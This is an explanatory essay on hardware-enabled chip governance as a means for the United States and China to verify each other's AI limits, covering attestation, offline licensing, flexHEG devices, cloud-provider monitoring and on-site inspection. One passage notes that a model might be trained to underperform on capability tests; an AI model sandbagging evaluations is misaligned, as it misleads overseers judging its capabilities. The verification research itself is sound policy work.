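# Hardware-enabled chip governance as a path to reciprocal US-China AI verification

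## The verification problem and the idea of using chips, to 2023

Hardware-enabled chip governance is the use of security features in AI chips, or in the hardware around them, to report on or limit what the chips do. These features are called hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). AI chips are the specialized data-center processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. The most demanding proposed use of HEMs is reciprocal verification between the United States and China, in which each country can check the other's compliance with a limit on AI by the same means and on the same terms.

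The two countries have no such limit yet. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November they agreed to keep humans in charge of major military AI decisions, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

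### Why checking is needed, and why inspectors are unwelcome

A government that halts a training run while its rival secretly continues weakens itself and may do little to reduce the danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may therefore refuse to restrain themselves unless they can check on each other. Looking at data center buildings does not help much, because a permitted run and a forbidden one can use the same chips and power and differ only in code and data, which the owner wants to hide.

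The traditional answer is on-site inspection, in which people from the other side or an international body visit a facility to examine it and its equipment. Inspectors in a data center might come near model weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model), customers' data, or military work on the same machines. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that inspections could also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organizes its training, which are less obvious secrets. Inspectors also cannot be made to forget what they have seen. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, contrasts them with computer code, which both sides can read in advance to make sure it retains and transmits nothing beyond the agreed result.

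Nuclear negotiators ran into this problem in the talks that led to the 1963 test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three. Khrushchev regarded anything more as spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks. He also objected to a detection system run by a single administrator, which he said would subject Soviet defense "to the will of a third party".

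In 1962 Soviet and American scientists endorsed a possible technical substitute for inspections, automatic seismic stations known as "black boxes" that would monitor a nuclear test ban. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, replied that inspections would still be needed because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes, and Kennedy declined to rely on the stations. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The treaty signed the next month banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests eliminated the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin.

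The black boxes are a close precedent for the chip proposals because both rely on a device on the other side's territory in place of a visiting inspector. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that after 1963 Washington and Moscow did accept inspections, first for intermediate-range missiles and then for long-range ones. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but the weaker systems before them did fail. Early inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite these inspections.

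### Three tasks, and what reciprocity requires

Verifying a US-China limit would involve three separate tasks:

1. Confirming declared chips. Each side reports what it has, and the other checks that the chips exist, match the report and have not been altered. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes inspectors comparing the chips' unique identifiers with a declared inventory.
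2. Confirming what those chips compute, for example that nobody used them for a training run above an agreed size.
3. Finding undeclared capacity, meaning AI chips or data centers that a party has not reported.

Success at one verification task can leave another unsolved. Checks on chip use work only on monitored chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges, and a determined violator might run a small secret data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing a data center's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw, which could expose extra chips in a known building but does not help find a secret one.

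A reciprocal scheme must also cover both sides' chips, including those that Chinese companies design. Each side must be able to trust the evidence, which is hard when a company under the other side's jurisdiction designed the chip and holds its keys. Neither side can have sole control of the evidence, because it could then forge or suppress reports, or use the system as a weapon. Khrushchev's complaint about the single administrator would apply here almost unchanged. Daley proposes a jointly governed technical secretariat that would receive narrowly specified reports and could request access when something looks wrong.

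### Why chips, and how they can report on themselves

Governments can use chips to monitor and control AI because chips are physical. Software and data can cross a border in seconds, but tens of thousands of processors need a building, power and cooling. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, also note that governments can count chips, withhold them from particular buyers, and trace them to a very small number of manufacturers. Controlling chips becomes less effective over time, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer of them. Some dangerous systems may never have needed many chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took less than a hundredth of the computation of models like GPT-4.

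The proposals for checking AI chips rely mostly on ordinary computer security technology, which iPhones also use. An iPhone runs an app only if the app carries a digital signature that traces back to Apple.

A security module is a small, isolated circuit with its own memory. It holds a private signing key that should never leave it, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the private key. When the chip starts, the module checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip, and halts if the signature is wrong. It should also block a return to older firmware, which may have a valid signature but lack the monitoring functions.

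Remote attestation lets a distant party make the same check:

1. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The module computes a hash of the software in use. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all.
3. The module signs the hash together with the random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, and compares the hash with a list of approved software.

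A valid answer shows that a chip with that key is running that software now, but it provides no evidence about undeclared chips.

The owner of a server can normally read or change anything on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of the processor designed to keep its contents and results out of the owner's reach. A program that both sides have agreed on could run there on one side's secret data and release only a verdict to the other. Nvidia's recent chips support this under the name confidential computing. Harack thinks it is probably good enough to start with for commercial models, but calls it potentially foolhardy to rely on current versions to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break them.

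### Shavit's 2023 proposal

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) combined these parts into a design for verifying large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The design assumes an opponent who will cheat only if they can hide it, and who may have help from a government's hackers.

First, at random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the portion of the model's weights in its memory to storage that the owner controls. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights. The firmware also hashes the copy and either keeps the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it commits the owner to them because no other weights will match it later.

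The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and gives the verifier hashes of it. To check a transcript, the two sides use a small cluster of chips that both trust, with no outside connection. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they repeat a few short segments and check that each ends close to the result in the transcript. They don't require an exact match because hardware noise makes one unlikely. If the transcript passes this check, programs on the same cluster can test whether the run broke a rule on total computation, training data or measured capability, without the verifier seeing the transcript itself.

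This is also the least finished part of the design. Researchers had already found ways to fake transcripts under earlier versions of the technique. Shavit needs a stronger version that withstands an owner who knows the true transcript and will spend more than the original training cost to disguise it, and leaves this as an open problem.

The arithmetic of sampling is more encouraging. Suppose a forbidden run uses a fraction $q$ of an owner's chips, and each chip in the run has a probability $w$ of holding an incriminating snapshot. If the verifier examines $s$ chips at random, the chance of missing the run is $(1-qw)^s$. To catch it with probability $p$ over a single inspection period, the verifier therefore needs

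$$s \geq \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-qw)}$$

Take an owner with 100,000 H100s and a run of about $10^{25}$ operations, some 17 times Chinchilla's. Finishing in 30 days would occupy roughly 3,800 chips at full use, so $q$ is about 0.038. With one snapshot every ten days on average, $w$ is about 0.95. A 90% chance of detection then takes around 63 chips a month, or 770 a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, about thirty times smaller, the figure is 24,300 a year. (Strictly, the guarantee covers runs of at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from below the limit incriminates nobody.)

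Shavit also estimated that a worldwide system would need 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The number of inspections needed to catch a training run of a given size rises with the stock of chips, so the number of inspectors would stay comparable to the IAEA's only if the size threshold for runs rose as well.

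Even if chips can sign their own reports, inspections are needed because the owner has physical access to the chips. Hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat attestation and signed firmware. Most such attacks damage the chip, though, and an inspector could find the damage afterwards, especially with tamper-evident packaging, which shows lasting signs of interference. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to prevent the interference, which is much harder. For each sampled chip, the verifier would therefore confirm the serial number, read the log and look for tampering.

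None of this has to happen inside the data center, because the owner could remove the storage from a server and ship the rest to a neutral site. This is probably the design's most attractive feature for a government that fears what a visitor might see, and it depends more on servers being easy to move than on cryptography. Inspectors would still need physical access to the hardware, but the building would be less exposed. Baker, writing at the same time, also assumed that inspections would be needed to confirm that chip mechanisms were present and intact.

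To address undeclared capacity, an international consortium would track chips from the factory to their owners and keep a directory, from which verifiers would choose samples to inspect. The chips' security features do little here, because verifiers would never select a chip that is missing from the directory.

Shavit acknowledges other weaknesses. Owners already had hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary features. Some newer chips would need exemptions, because firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modeling. A state might also corrupt the supply chain, or a chipmaker might collude with its own government to add a hidden way to switch off the log. As a partial remedy for this last risk, which bears directly on reciprocity, Shavit proposes security modules with open designs that a suspicious country could examine for itself.

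### The export controls of 2022 and 2023

Shavit hoped that verified agreement on how Chinese companies used AI chips might prevent or reverse American restrictions on selling them. By then, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment. These controls, imposed on October 7, 2022, were meant to hold back China's military modernization and surveillance. A year later, the bureau kept the China-wide licensing requirement, changed the thresholds that determine which chips need a license, and added measures against circumvention (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

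In its new chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security requested public comment on "technical solutions" that would stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train powerful models. Chips with such a feature could be exempt from the controls. The bureau's example was a fixed set, in which each chip can exchange data at high speed only with a specified group of others. Up to 256 AI chips might communicate freely among themselves, with traffic beyond the group limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device would identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, and a tamper-proof module would protect its key. The bureau wanted designs that would be hard to circumvent, along with estimates of cost, timing and demand.

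By Shavit's figures, 256 H100s at full use could train Chinchilla in under four weeks but would take about 16 years to train a projected one-trillion-parameter successor. Such a cap made sense as a way to slow the largest training runs, but it was entirely one-sided, because it would apply to chips that American companies sold abroad and Beijing would learn nothing about American data centers. RAND, an American research organization, took up the request in early 2024 in a report whose subtitle repeated the bureau's wording.

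## The RAND, CNAS and cloud-provider proposals of early 2024

In January 2024, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, each published a paper written chiefly to make American export controls work better. In March, a third group of researchers proposed that companies that rent out AI chips should help governments enforce AI rules. None of these papers is a plan for the United States and China to check each other, and some features that suit export control are drawbacks in a reciprocal arrangement.

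### Offline licensing and the fixed set

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) discussed the exemption that the Bureau of Industry and Security had offered for chips with built-in limits. It described the fixed set, a limit the bureau had already outlined, and a second limit called offline licensing. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid license, which must be renewed periodically but doesn't require a constant network connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) explains how both would work.

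Offline licensing has four steps:

1. The license provider, which could be a regulator or the chipmaker, writes a short digital file that allows one particular chip to do a set amount of work, and signs it with a private key.
2. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature against the provider's public key, which sits in memory that the owner cannot change, and checks that the license is meant for this chip.
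3. A meter on the chip counts the work as the chip does it.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new license.

Kulp and colleagues considered several quantities the meter could count, including hours of operation, energy, arithmetic operations and the volume of data moving to and from memory. Modern chips already track many of these. James Petrie, who published a more detailed licensing design in 2024, prefers clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because they are easy to count, relatively hard to falsify, and a fair proxy for the operations in a training run. The idea has a commercial precedent in Intel processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a license, though that system did not have to withstand a government's attempts to defeat it.

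A license is weak evidence of what a chip has been doing. The license provider knows roughly the maximum work a chip could have done since its last renewal, but not whether that work was training a model or serving one to customers. Offline licensing is mainly a means of enforcement, since the provider can enforce its wishes by declining to renew. Washington might like that power over exported chips, but it would be very unlikely to give Beijing the same power over American data centers.

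O'Gara and colleagues suggest that several parties could issue licenses jointly, which might support international agreements, but they leave the design to later research. Such a system is hard to design. If the US and Chinese governments both had to sign every license, either could shut down the other's data centers by refusing, but if one signature were enough, each government could license itself.

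The fixed set limits the size of a cluster rather than the amount of work. The manufacturer assembles each permitted group of chips into a pod. The chips check for unauthorized changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they detect one.

This is attractive for a treaty because a verifier would need to establish only that the pods are intact, not what they are computing. But chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a pod that accepts no new chips is hard to repair. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version in which a trusted authority can raise or lower the number of chips each chip may connect to. That makes repairs easier but brings back the problem of who the authority is. Both versions also depend on large training runs continuing to need fast connections, and developers are trying to reduce that need.

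A reciprocal version at the size the bureau had suggested would also require American companies to break up the clusters they use to train their best models.

O'Gara and colleagues wrote their report after an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They assessed location verification, licensing, limits on clusters and signed reports about training runs, and found unsolved research problems in all four. They considered methods that can be added to existing chips especially valuable, because a mechanism that requires a new chip design could take several years to reach production, and companies would keep installing chips without it in the meantime.

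### CNAS's security module

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, begins with the flaws in export controls. They must be broad to be effective, which hurts American chip companies and encourages foreign buyers to do without American technology. Smugglers still get around them. If the chips themselves could enforce the terms of sale, the US government could target particular users and uses instead of whole countries.

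The proposal separates verification from enforcement. A chip's user makes a claim, for example about how much computation a training run took or which dataset it used, and the chip's trusted execution environment lets another party confirm it. Enforcement relies on an operating license much like RAND's and is meant for users who refuse a legally required check or who obtained the chip in violation of an export agreement.

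A hardened security module on every high-performance data-center chip would support both functions. It would let the chip operate only if the firmware, the software and, where the rules required one, the license were valid and up to date. Owners would therefore have to install fixes for any security flaws that were found.

Compulsory updates are good security practice, but they're awkward between rivals because whoever signs the updates can change what the chip does. In a reciprocal arrangement, each government would want to examine every update before accepting it, and known flaws would stay unpatched in the meantime.

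CNAS points out that leading companies' chips already have many of the necessary parts. Google, for instance, uses on-chip features to check remotely that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised. These commercial features are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and CNAS expects that protection to be the main technical challenge. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of work. If they had started when the report was published, they would have finished between mid-2025 and early 2028, and chips already in use would still have had to be replaced or upgraded.

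How much protection is enough depends on the opponent. CNAS distinguishes three settings:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be discovered.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught.
- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large amounts and do not care who notices.

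A working US-China agreement would probably fall in the covertly adversarial category, and Shavit also assumed a covert opponent. It would become openly adversarial if one government decided to break out of the agreement.

Tamper-evident chips suit the covert setting, but someone has to inspect them. CNAS writes that tamper-evidence could be sufficient where "occasional physical inspections of the hardware are possible". Its plan, the most optimistic of the early chip proposals, adds tamper-proofing later, and even then aims only to make inspections "less necessary". The plan also needs a way to track who owns each chip.

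O'Gara and colleagues explain that the protection is hard to build because chip security has mostly guarded users' secrets against outsiders, whereas a verification mechanism has to resist tampering by the user. They suggest layering several defenses, confining the monitoring to a small, well-protected component, using mathematical proof to check the most critical software, and auditing the results regularly. A chip might also disable itself or erase data when it detects interference.

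These measures have practical drawbacks. A sealed enclosure makes cooling and repairs harder, and even rare false alarms become frequent in a large cluster. If each chip raised one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day.

CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department reward chipmakers with market access for building in the features. For companies that did so, the department could promise not to extend export controls to new countries, or could relax its policy of normally refusing licenses for lower-risk customers in China. A follow-up from CNAS (2024) that December kept this incentive, recommending a defined set of features that would exempt exported hardware from new restrictions. The incentive gives American chipmakers a reason to add the features but gives Chinese chipmakers none, and reciprocal verification would need chips from both.

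In its January paper, CNAS presents international agreements as a later application. It thinks chips could provide "a trustworthy verification platform" and so make more kinds of agreement possible, without the slow and complex structures of a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also reasons that only a few countries would have to coordinate, because a small group of allies controls the supply chain for the most advanced chips. That helps with controlling exports to China, but an agreement with China would include a party outside that group.

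An early criticism of both chip papers was that their designs amount to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops people from copying films or running software they have not paid for. The resemblance is real, since in each case a device enforces someone else's rules against the person who owns it. CNAS itself likens operating licenses to the product licenses that unlock proprietary software. Its defense is that the system needs no secret monitoring and no back doors, because users choose to prove particular claims, and that it should apply mainly to specialized data-center chips. (It leaves room for limited mechanisms on consumer graphics chips if they come under export controls.)

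That is a fair answer about privacy, but the comparison also raises doubts about security. One cracked copy of a film can supply everybody, whereas someone training a large model would have to defeat the protection on thousands of chips. That is harder to do and to hide, unless the chips share a software weakness. CNAS's compulsory updates are meant to deal with shared weaknesses, so it matters a great deal who signs them.

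### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Many AI developers rent their chips from compute providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which already measure their customers' use of the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using these companies as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as governments use banks to combat money laundering. Providers would have four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would record who used how much computation. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and what customers say about their work. As enforcers, they could cut off customers who broke the rules.

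The paper was mainly about domestic regulation. Its case study was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required AI developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations and American cloud providers to report such runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Providers can learn a good deal without reading a customer's code or data:

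| Information | What it can show | Did providers collect it in early 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips requested and hours of use | The most computation a customer could have done | Yes, for billing |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether many chips are working on one task, and what kind | Yes, for maintenance |
| Activity of each chip's processor and memory | A closer estimate of the amount and type of work | Some did |
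| Code, training data and model settings | What the customer is actually building | No |

The simplest estimate of a customer's computation is

$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the peak speed of each, $u$ is the share of that speed the customer achieves, and $t$ is the time. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of $10^{26}$ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, if $u$ is 34%. The chip speed behind the earlier sampling example gives fewer than 40,000. On either figure, a provider would have had few customers to watch.

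Telling training from other work is less certain. Classifiers that researchers had trained on measurements from more than 3,000 AI chip workloads could distinguish ten types of model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had run most of the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator. Customers might also disguise their work, though this would usually make it less efficient.

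A customer could also divide a run among several providers. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult at the largest scale. If the reporting threshold is slightly above today's models and the next generation needs about ten times as much computation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold, and few companies can supply that much. This difficulty depends on the providers being independent of the developer, because a government that wanted to hide a run could direct all the providers in its territory.

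The same difficulty arises within a single company. Google builds data centers for its own models, and at the time OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, as Anthropic did with Amazon. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that a developer and its provider may both profit from false reports. They suggest whistleblower schemes, stricter regulation of the providers, "or even direct inspections by the regulator". Inspectors therefore return to the plan when the provider is not neutral, and almost no provider would be neutral in a US-China agreement.

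Neither government has much reason to trust the other's companies. Heim and colleagues cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese companies to assist state intelligence work if directed, and a 2022 case in which the United States used its foreign surveillance powers to make Microsoft open at least 42,000 accounts to it. They think confidential computing could prevent governments from forcing providers to hand over customers' data.

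That protects secrets, but a government could also order a provider to underreport. Billing records and power readings come from the provider's own systems, so a rival government would have no reason to believe them without an independent check. Chips that signed their own measurements could provide part of that check.

For international coordination, Heim and colleagues take as a model the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that promotes common rules against money laundering. They also consider a "club" whose members would get access to advanced chips in return for adopting the oversight rules. The club would work only while the United States and its partners kept their lead in chips, and it would pressure China without giving China a way to check American companies. Heim and colleagues describe cooperation between the two rivals as a key challenge and say verification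 between countries needs further work.

American law also limits what the United States could offer to disclose. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) examines the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and the First, which restricts the government's power to compel speech. Lu expects courts to allow reporting of usage totals and payment details, because customers knowingly give these to the provider. The Supreme Court took a similar view of dialed telephone numbers in 1979, but distinguished them from the content of the calls. Training data that a customer has encrypted is more like that content, and Lu argues that the Fourth Amendment would probably protect it.

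Under the First Amendment, the government can usually make companies disclose plain facts about their business. Requiring a provider to judge whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes is harder to defend, because that judgment is an opinion. Lu thinks that forcing providers to write software that breaks their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. The courts have not settled the point. In 2016 Apple resisted an FBI demand for software to unlock an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before any final ruling.

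Heim and colleagues had already rejected giving providers direct access to customers' code and data, so Lu's objection applies mostly to governments that might go further. An agreement with China would not remove the problem, since a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Lu sees a partial solution in chip firmware that collects only the information needed to show compliance, so that the provider never has to look at the data. But the facts easiest to report, such as total computation, are not necessarily the best indicators of danger. American negotiators could currently offer usage totals with some legal confidence, but proving what a company had trained would depend on technology that can do so without exposing the underlying data.

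## Whether chips could replace inspectors: research from 2024 to 2026

The licensing schemes of early 2024 leave control with a single party, whoever signs the licenses or updates. The most developed attempt to share that control is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a device that would serve as a neutral third party for rival states, which cannot find one among themselves. Its designers published an interim version in August 2024. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the fuller three-part study that followed in April 2025.

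### The guarantee processor

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through this processor. Checking a training run would work roughly like this:

1. Each guarantee processor records what its own AI chip does, for instance how many operations it performs.
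2. The processors exchange signed, encrypted records, so that they can add up work spread across thousands of chips.
3. They release only a statement that both sides have agreed on, such as that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train. The exact number stays secret.

If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper detector wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs the statements. It could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The detector is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely, which matters to a government that fears sabotage.

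A flexHEG could help with two of the three verification tasks. It could confirm a declared chip's identity and approximate location, and it could show what the chip had computed. It could also support a claim that nobody had trained a model above the limit on a particular set of devices, but it would reveal nothing about chips outside that set.

Some rules are also much easier to check than others. Counting operations is relatively simple, but testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities is harder because a developer might train it to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. A chip also can't detect how someone will use its output, since a search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

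Petrie and colleagues expect the first versions to be funded because of export controls and companies' fear of theft. These versions might use a modified network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. If governments later wanted to check each other, experts from each side would review the design files and source code and take sample devices apart. Until then, the system would rely on chips whose production no outsider had watched.

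### How two states could share control

A flexHEG can only report, or it can also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a small group of major states should all have to sign any change to the rules. Each device would hold those states' public keys from assembly and reject an update that lacked any of their signatures. Each firmware version would expire after perhaps three months, so owners could not keep using an old one. Expiry requires a trustworthy clock inside the device, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists among the requirements for the guarantee processor.

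Expiry would let a state lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of signatories, such as a majority, extend the current version. If the chips also needed operating licenses, a license from any one major state could be enough, so a chip would stop only if all of those states refused.

These arrangements are awkward for two countries. A majority would require both, so either Washington or Beijing could still block an extension. Letting one signature extend the rules would solve that, but a state could then publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centers. Chips could report which version they were running, but the government might say that any chips that didn't report had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that won't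 approve two conflicting versions, and leave the details to further research. The single-license rule prevents a shutdown only because each state could license itself.

The alternative is to leave enforcement out, so that the devices report violations and governments decide what to do. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when such an agreement would last. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state and winning an AI race is worth $W$. Losing the race, or a catastrophe that harms both sides, is worth nothing. If $d$ is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and $p$ is the chance that the first state to cheat would otherwise win, cheating does not pay as long as

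$$W(1-d)p < 1$$

With $W = 1.5$ and $d = 0.1$, cheating would make sense only if a state had a better than 74% chance of winning. If it valued victory at 2, the threshold would drop to 56%. These values are guesses, and the model leaves out a great deal, but it does illustrate the purpose of verification. Early detection lets the other side respond quickly, which keeps $p$ close to one half.

Automatic enforcement could raise $p$, because a state that secretly broke the devices would escape the rules while its rival's chips remained restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, provided it dealt with the original danger. It would also suit the two governments, since neither would want the other to be able to shut off its chips.

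### What people would still do on site

FlexHEGs are one of several options. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 specialists, describe six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle check compliance with an agreement on its own, so a flaw in one would not make the whole system fail.

| Layer | Evidence | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Inspect random chips for tampering, unless the chips are tamper-proof |
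| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Install the taps and routinely inspect a sample |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings | Install the sensors and routinely inspect a sample |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | Meet employees regularly |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Question employees |
| National intelligence | Agents, intercepted messages and hacking | Nothing that requires the other side's consent |

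The first layer gives the most precise picture of a chip's work, but its security record is poor. By Intel's count, researchers in 2024 found 55 vulnerabilities in the technologies Intel and AMD use for confidential computing and for verifying that a processor is genuine.

Off-chip monitoring checks computation with separate devices, such as taps and sensors, attached to servers, networks or power lines. A verifier would compare their readings with the owner's declarations. If the declared work takes suspiciously long or the chips draw more power than it needs, the chips may also be doing something else. Because this method infers a chip's activity from outside, a small violation could fall within the margin of error. The most thorough taps would have to capture traffic between individual chips, which would require redesigning proprietary hardware. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic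 unless the owner shares the key.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that countries could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware. Most of these agreements are about cooperation, such as pooling resources for a shared project, so the finding is only weakly encouraging for a US-China limit. On whether countries could verify rules about what data centers compute, they answer "No" today and "Yes" after five years of serious effort.

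Harack and colleagues see two ways to do this. One uses the confidential computing features already on some chips, and the other uses new networking hardware. Both produce cryptographic commitments to the owner's data, like the hashes in Shavit's design. The owner later submits the data to a neutral data center, which both countries built and secured together, for checking. They think off-chip devices might take only months of focused work, compared with several years for new on-chip features.

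Both routes assume that the two sides first inspect all the hardware in every relevant data center and then monitor it continuously. The devices could spare inspectors from examining code and data, but someone would still have to inspect the machines. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centers built in containers, which the owner could move to an undisclosed location. This would protect the building more than the equipment, as would Shavit's idea of shipping storage to a neutral site.

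Limits on the connections between chips might need less monitoring, because inspectors would check only the connections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) includes such limits, and RAND's fixed set is a built-in version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates external limits, such as those set by cables and switches, as achievable in the near term and limits built into the chips as speculative.

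Startups have already weakened the case for both by training models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether the largest models could be trained this way.

### Trusting a rival's hardware

China has little reason to trust a verification feature in a chip that an American company designed, and its regulators have already accused Nvidia of selling chips with security risks. Aarne and Petrie mention earlier speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Harack and colleagues point out that examining the whole structure of an advanced chip would destroy it, so a buyer can't resolve these doubts by inspection.

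Verifiable manufacturing is one reply. A guarantee processor or sensor need not be as fast as an AI chip, so the two countries could make it together in an older, less secret factory. Aarne and Petrie would station representatives of each bloc there, have outsiders test the products, and send every customer a random assortment. Inspectors would also take apart perhaps one device in a thousand. If someone slipped in $n$ altered devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

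$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

That is 63% for 1,000 devices but under 10% for 100. Sampling at this rate is better at preventing a large secret training run than at preventing model theft, which may require only one compromised device.

If the two countries could not cooperate even that far, each might supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be useless without a matching flaw in the other. But a state could presumably build its processor to produce mismatched outputs and halt its rival's chips, the power that the shared controls are supposed to remove.

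Off-chip monitoring avoids some of these problems because the monitoring devices can be simple. Both sides could use the same published design, scan the devices before installing them, and physically restrict what they transmit. Neither side would need to trust the AI chips.

The same difficulty arises when the verifier wants to repeat some of the declared work. American verifiers might need Huawei chips to rerun a Chinese company's training, and those chips could contain a hidden flaw that helps fake the result. Baker and colleagues suggest having the owner convert the code to run on the verifier's hardware, then comparing the results. Emulating the foreign chip in software would cost about 10,000 times as much as running it, so it would be practical only for very small tests.

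### Older and Chinese-made chips

Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have implemented or announced confidential computing, so some Chinese-made chips have the basic ingredients. But neither Chinese nor American chips have a version that a rival government would trust. Harack and colleagues think any new on-chip feature might need the active participation of both Nvidia and Huawei.

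Older chips are a problem for both sides. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The total stock is now several times larger. Taps and sensors could monitor chips already in use. Precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip. Using one per server rack would be far easier but less accurate.

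Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records. Owners would then return some chips for new security hardware, and inspectors would make random visits to check that the rest were still with their registered owners and not part of a large unregistered cluster. The chips with the fewest security features would thus need the most visits, and these chips would be most common in an agreement's first years.

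### Finding undeclared capacity

Chip features cannot reveal a data center that its owner has hidden, although locks built into the chips would still block forbidden work there. Older chips have no such locks, so verifiers would have to check sales records for missing chips and search overhead imagery for secret buildings.

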